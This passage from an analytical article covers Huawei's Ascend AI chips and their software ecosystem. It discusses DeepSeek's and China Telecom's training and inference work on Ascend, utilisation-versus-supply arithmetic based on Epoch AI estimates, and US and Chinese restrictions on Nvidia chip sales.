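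*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that chips constantly exchanged pieces of the model over the fast links inside each SuperPoD, while only combined parameter updates crossed the slower links between SuperPoDs. This freed enough memory to train without assembly-line stages, which avoided the idle time that Pangu Ultra's team had worked to reduce. On a 1,024-chip test cluster, where a training step took 31.8 seconds, rewriting part of the sparse-attention calculation cut the step by 15.2%.

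This is the best public evidence that an organisation outside Huawei can pre-train a large, competitive model on Ascend. But China Telecom isn't a typical customer. It is state-owned and worked closely with Huawei's hardware and framework, and Huawei promoted the result on its own social media account, as 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) reports. Xing4.1-Preview also has less than a fifth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training a model as large as V4-Pro at a private lab with more freedom to choose would be a harder test.

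### DeepSeek's return to Ascend

DeepSeek kept preparing for Chinese chips. In August 2025, the month of the R2 story, it released V3.1, which it had trained with a format called UE8M0 FP8. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek had chosen the format for the next generation of Chinese chips. In such formats, a block of 8-bit numbers shares a scale factor. UE8M0 stores only the factor's exponent, so the factor is always a power of two, which the hardware can apply with little computation. According to TMTPost, the Ascend 950 supports FP8 and also MXFP8, a standard that uses the same kind of scale factor. The Ascend 950 therefore removes one likely obstacle to training R2 on Ascend.

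DeepSeek adapted V4 to Ascend in April 2026. On 30 September it released an Ascend version of the programming language TileLang and five libraries that match those it had already published for Nvidia chips. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, DeepEP moves data between chips, FlashMLA handles sparse attention, TileKernels covers vector calculations and memory access, and DeepSelect filters data (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*). DeepSeek said the libraries came close to the hardware's performance limit in several key tests.

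To multiply two matrices in TileLang, a developer writes a loop using a few of the commands described in *TileLang* (2025). `T.copy` fetches a tile of each matrix, and `T.gemm` multiplies the two tiles and adds the product to a running total. After the loop, another `T.copy` writes the total back to main memory. Separate commands let the developer overlap copying with calculation or change the data's layout in memory. TileLang's compiler converts the program into the internal format of TVM, an open-source compiler, and then generates code for the chip.

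On Ascend, TileLang wraps the low-level instructions of Ascend C, so developers no longer have to write out every data transfer. Huawei's staff had to write the Ascend version of DeepSeek's earlier attention operator, but in this release DeepSeek publishes Ascend versions itself, with Huawei's help.

On 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour period. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median time to the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then produced roughly 138 tokens per second. The first token came quickly because most of the input tokens were already in a cache. Processing them all afresh in that time would have required about 350,000 tokens per second for each request.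 The output speed is the more useful figure, and it shows that Ascend can run a commercial service for a leading lab.

### From operators to a finished training run

DeepSeek says every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. This suggests it is seriously interested in training on Ascend, because training needs companion operators that inference doesn't. But DeepSeek also says TileLang implements only most of the operators for V4's training. The new libraries may cover the rest.

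Labs need more than a complete set of operators to train models on Ascend. An operator runs on one chip for a fraction of a second, whereas a training run has to keep thousands of chips synchronised for months. DeepSeek and Huawei have been optimising a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. If each chip fails on average once every five years, a group of 128 has a failure about every two weeks, so a team could test it for days without seeing one. With 8,192 chips, a failure comes about every five hours. The software then has to detect the failure, replace the chip and resume from a saved copy several times a day, without losing much work.

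Communication also gets harder as the cluster grows. In the Shenzhen project, it took more than half of the chips' working time before tuning, and faster operators alone would not have reduced it. An operator may also pass every short test but have a small numerical bias that damages the model after trillions of tokens. The usual way to find such a bias is to train for a long time and compare the results with a run on trusted hardware.

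DeepSeek proved its TileLang approach on Nvidia chips first, and its September announcement doesn't mention a completed frontier training run on Ascend. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, nevertheless expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. They call Huawei's ecosystem mature. Their judgement carries some weight because they benchmarked the hardware themselves, but they tested the 950PR, which Huawei sells mainly for inference.

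### Xu's forecast for 2027

Huawei intends the 950DT for training. At a press round table on 17 September 2026, Xu said that SuperPoDs with this chip were still in testing and that he expected large-scale supply to begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. He described the training tests as "pretty good" and said that "a lot of AI model training" would run on these machines from 2027. Huawei's summary of the round table appears in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026).

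The forecast is more believable than it would have been a year earlier. China Telecom has finished a large run on the older 910C, the 950 series supports DeepSeek's number format, and DeepSeek has written much of the software it would need. But Xu's company sells the chips, and he gave no test figures. "A lot" could also mean many small and medium-sized runs, which would fulfil his forecast even if the leading labs kept their largest models on Nvidia chips.

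Liao Heng said at the same event that six or seven Chinese labs would aim to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, at least 35 times the size of Xing4.1-Preview. Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips for such work. If these chips also failed once every five years on average, a chip in the cluster would fail about every ten minutes. Success with 8,192 chips is therefore limited evidence that the larger cluster will work.

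A journalist asked Xu how he would get Chinese labs to train on Ascend. Xu, who had earlier talked about engineers' habits, now said the outcome would depend more on how many chips Huawei could supply than on how hard it pushed the labs.

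## How much software matters to China's compute self-sufficiency

At the September round table, Xu called self-sufficiency an "inevitable path" for China, both in chips and across the semiconductor industry. According to the summary on LiveNews.co.nz, he accepted that Huawei's chips might be less advanced, but said customers would not have to worry about getting them. He also said that, based on Huawei's data, Ascend had passed Nvidia in China, though he admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

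A journalist asked Xu about calls by leading US AI companies to slow AI development. He replied that the sense of risk might be weaker in China because its labs were less advanced, and that they needed to speed up until they could feel the risks too. But he also called for balancing development with risk management.

If supply now determines how many labs use Ascend, as Xu said, better software won't sell many more chips in the near term. But it can still increase China's computing power by getting more work out of each chip.

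### Huawei's position in China

Figures from the market research firm IDC seem to contradict Xu. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips and 572,000 Huawei ones shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's had risen from just over 300,000.

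Xu gave no period and didn't say whether he was counting chips, revenue or computing power. Huawei could have passed Nvidia over the summer, after IDC's period ended. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC also doesn't specify which Nvidia products it counted. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has clearly fallen in any case. Blablová and Rahman put it at 90% before the US export controls, and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it at 50% in May 2025.

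### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. To compare total computing power, Epoch AI converts each chip's peak computing rate into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which came out in 2022. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce about 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia.

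Xu and Epoch AI can both be right, because Xu was talking about the Chinese market and Epoch AI compares worldwide output. Most of Nvidia's best chips go to customers outside China.

Epoch AI thinks the main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed beside the processor. HBM feeds data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory does. The US restricted its export to China from the end of 2024, and Chinese manufacturers are only starting to produce it in volume. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei copes:

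| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips therefore use foreign HBM. That weakens Xu's point about assured supply, since Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year and smuggled supply is hard to rely on. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling estimate is speculative, but the shortage doesn't depend on it. With only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output.

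Epoch AI also considers CANN years behind CUDA, which would make the real gap wider than it is on paper. As evidence, it cites DeepSeek's failed R2 run, which is now an old example, and Chinese labs' continued preference for Nvidia chips.

### What better software would add

A simple calculation separates the effect of software from the effect of supply:

usable compute = paper compute × utilisation

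Suppose Ascend chips reach 30% utilisation, as Huawei's did when it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, and Nvidia chips reach 45%. Both are round numbers for illustration. Nvidia's usable output would then be 23 million × 0.45, or 10.35 million H100-equivalents. The table compares Huawei's usable output with that figure under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Ascend utilisation | Huawei's usable output | Share of Nvidia's |
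|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 264,000 | 2.6% |
| Software as good as Nvidia's | 45% | 396,000 | 3.8% |
| Twice as many chips, same software | 30% | 528,000 | 5.1% |
| Perfect software | 100% | 880,000 | 8.5% |

Matching Nvidia's software would raise Huawei's usable compute by half, but Nvidia would still have about 26 times as much. Even raising utilisation from 30% to 100%, which no real workload achieves, would only multiply Huawei's usable compute by 3.3, leaving it below a tenth of Nvidia's. More chips could make a much larger difference. In a rough scenario that is optimistic about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its output this year.

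But a 50% improvement from software is a lot for a country short of chips. It is equivalent to another 750,000 Ascend chips this year, and it needs no extra high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For the chips Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026, the same improvement would be equivalent to 286,000 more. That is more than Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped combined, based on IDC's market shares.

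Some customers also start with utilisation well below 30%, as the Shenzhen institute did before nearly tripling it. If most Ascend customers still use untuned software, China has more to gain than the example suggests.

The calculation works less well for the decode stage of inference, where memory speed matters more than peak computing rate. Ascend compares better with Nvidia on memory speed. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.4% of Nvidia's in memory bandwidth and roughly 0.5% in computing power. Software still affects decode speed, but it can't make the memory faster.

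### The case that software matters more

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which gives the software more to coordinate. Its new SuperPoD, the Atlas 950, connects up to 8,192 chips closely enough to work as one computer. On paper, it matches the computing power of about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips at 4-bit precision. A program that would run on 1,200 Nvidia chips therefore has to be divided among nearly seven times as many of Huawei's.

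The chips in a SuperPoD are also not equally well connected. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that all can send data at full speed at once. Huawei can't do that for 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, it links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight of those groups through another layer of switches. Huawei advertises a high data rate per chip, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip may still queue at a busy switch.

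The software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Suppose a training program splits each large matrix among 64 chips, which exchange partial results after every multiplication. The results travel over short links if all 64 chips are in the same rack, but if the scheduler scatters them across the SuperPoD, the results have to share links with other programs' traffic and the chips spend more time waiting.

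Mixture-of-experts models may suit this design better. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and run. Huawei says 96% of the messages between chips are two bytes long, so the time it takes to send a message matters more than how much data a link can carry. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well the whole SuperPoD performs, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of its theoretical computing power customers will get.

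Inference software can make an even larger difference. Epoch AI cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ran different inference engines on the same hardware, one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At about 35 tokens per second for each user, one engine produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and another produced 9,228. Further optimisations can take the difference beyond tenfold.

A fivefold gain would be far larger than the 50% in the example. But Nvidia's customers can use the faster engine too, so the engine narrows the gap only if Ascend is further from its own limit than Nvidia is. If bad software held Ascend to a fifth of Nvidia's utilisation, Huawei's usable output would be about 0.8% of Nvidia's. Fixing the software completely would raise that to 3.8%, the ratio on paper. To exceed 3.8%, Huawei would need better utilisation than Nvidia, or more or faster chips.

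The calculation also leaves out runs that fail. A lab that can't finish a training run, as reportedly happened with R2, gets almost nothing from its chips, however high their utilisation was while they worked. Training software therefore has to be reliable enough to use before a few more points of utilisation matter.

Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software lead to its work with frontier labs, which push the hardware hard enough to expose slow operators, poor memory management and communication bottlenecks. Nvidia fixes these problems in software and takes them into account when it designs the next chip. In the longer term, Chinese labs could give Huawei similar feedback. Their shortage of computing power gives them a strong reason to optimise, and because many of them already publish their models, they may tell Huawei more about their designs than US labs would tell Nvidia.

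Something like this has already started. DeepSeek has published its own tools for Ascend, and the 950 supports the CUDA-like programming style that developers wanted. Huawei used chip area to support that style while it was shrinking the chip. Epoch AI estimates that the 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and that the 950 has two of about 400.

Feedback can help Huawei use its chip area better, but it can't provide more advanced factories. In the next generation of chips, TSMC, which makes Nvidia's, will fit about twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as SMIC, which makes Huawei's. Huawei plans for the 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950, and most of that gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Feedback should become more important around then, because Epoch AI expects memory to be less scarce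 and the speed of each chip to matter more.

### How Beijing and Washington restrict Nvidia

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but China now also keeps many of them out. In April 2025 the US required licences for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia was selling in China, but let sales resume in July. That month Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20's security, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025).

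The pattern repeated with the much stronger H200. President Trump agreed to allow sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, and the US later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing then set its own limits. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) describes a July report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that companies had to keep most of their US-approved chips outside the mainland.

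About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two anonymous people cited by AsiaOne. An H200 has about the same peak computing rate as an H100, so at 45% utilisation these chips would supply 270,000 usable H100-equivalents, slightly more than Huawei's 2026 output at 30% utilisation. Beijing is giving up a great deal of computing power in the short term to make companies rely less on Nvidia.

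On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that Beijing's limits were a major cause of the halt.

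Two days later, a new US rule made it harder for Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned customers.

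Huang often argued that US controls forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. The controls clearly helped Huawei, but lifting them wouldn't bring the whole market back. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing blocked most of them.

### Whether forced demand builds an ecosystem

Many Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that US rules allow. That is twice as many units as Huawei will make this year. Some of this demand reflects the shortage, but companies that saw Ascend as an equal substitute would probably not pay triple for an H200.

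A company that buys Ascend chips mainly because officials want it to can contribute little to CANN's development. It can run finished models with standard operators, ask Huawei's engineers to fix any problems, and keep its own best engineers on CUDA. Beijing's policy makes this easier by steering Chinese chips towards inference and letting in some H200s for training. Ascend could then gain a large share of the market while its training software got much less testing. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) described roughly this split in July.

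Forced demand could still build an ecosystem if the right companies have to depend on the chips. China's big internet companies largely did not use CANN in its early years, but they now face that pressure. When a fault in CANN slows a service that ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent depends on, the company has a reason to fix the fault, even if it was forced to buy the chips.

But these companies can satisfy Beijing without buying from Huawei. Alibaba owns the chipmaker T-Head, and Baidu owns another, Kunlunxin. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Some Chinese chipmakers keep their software close to CUDA, which Xu refused to do, so pressure to buy Chinese chips may lead some companies to keep writing CUDA-style code for a different chip. Huawei's shortage makes this more likely, because a company that can't get enough Ascend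 chips needs other chips for its engineers.
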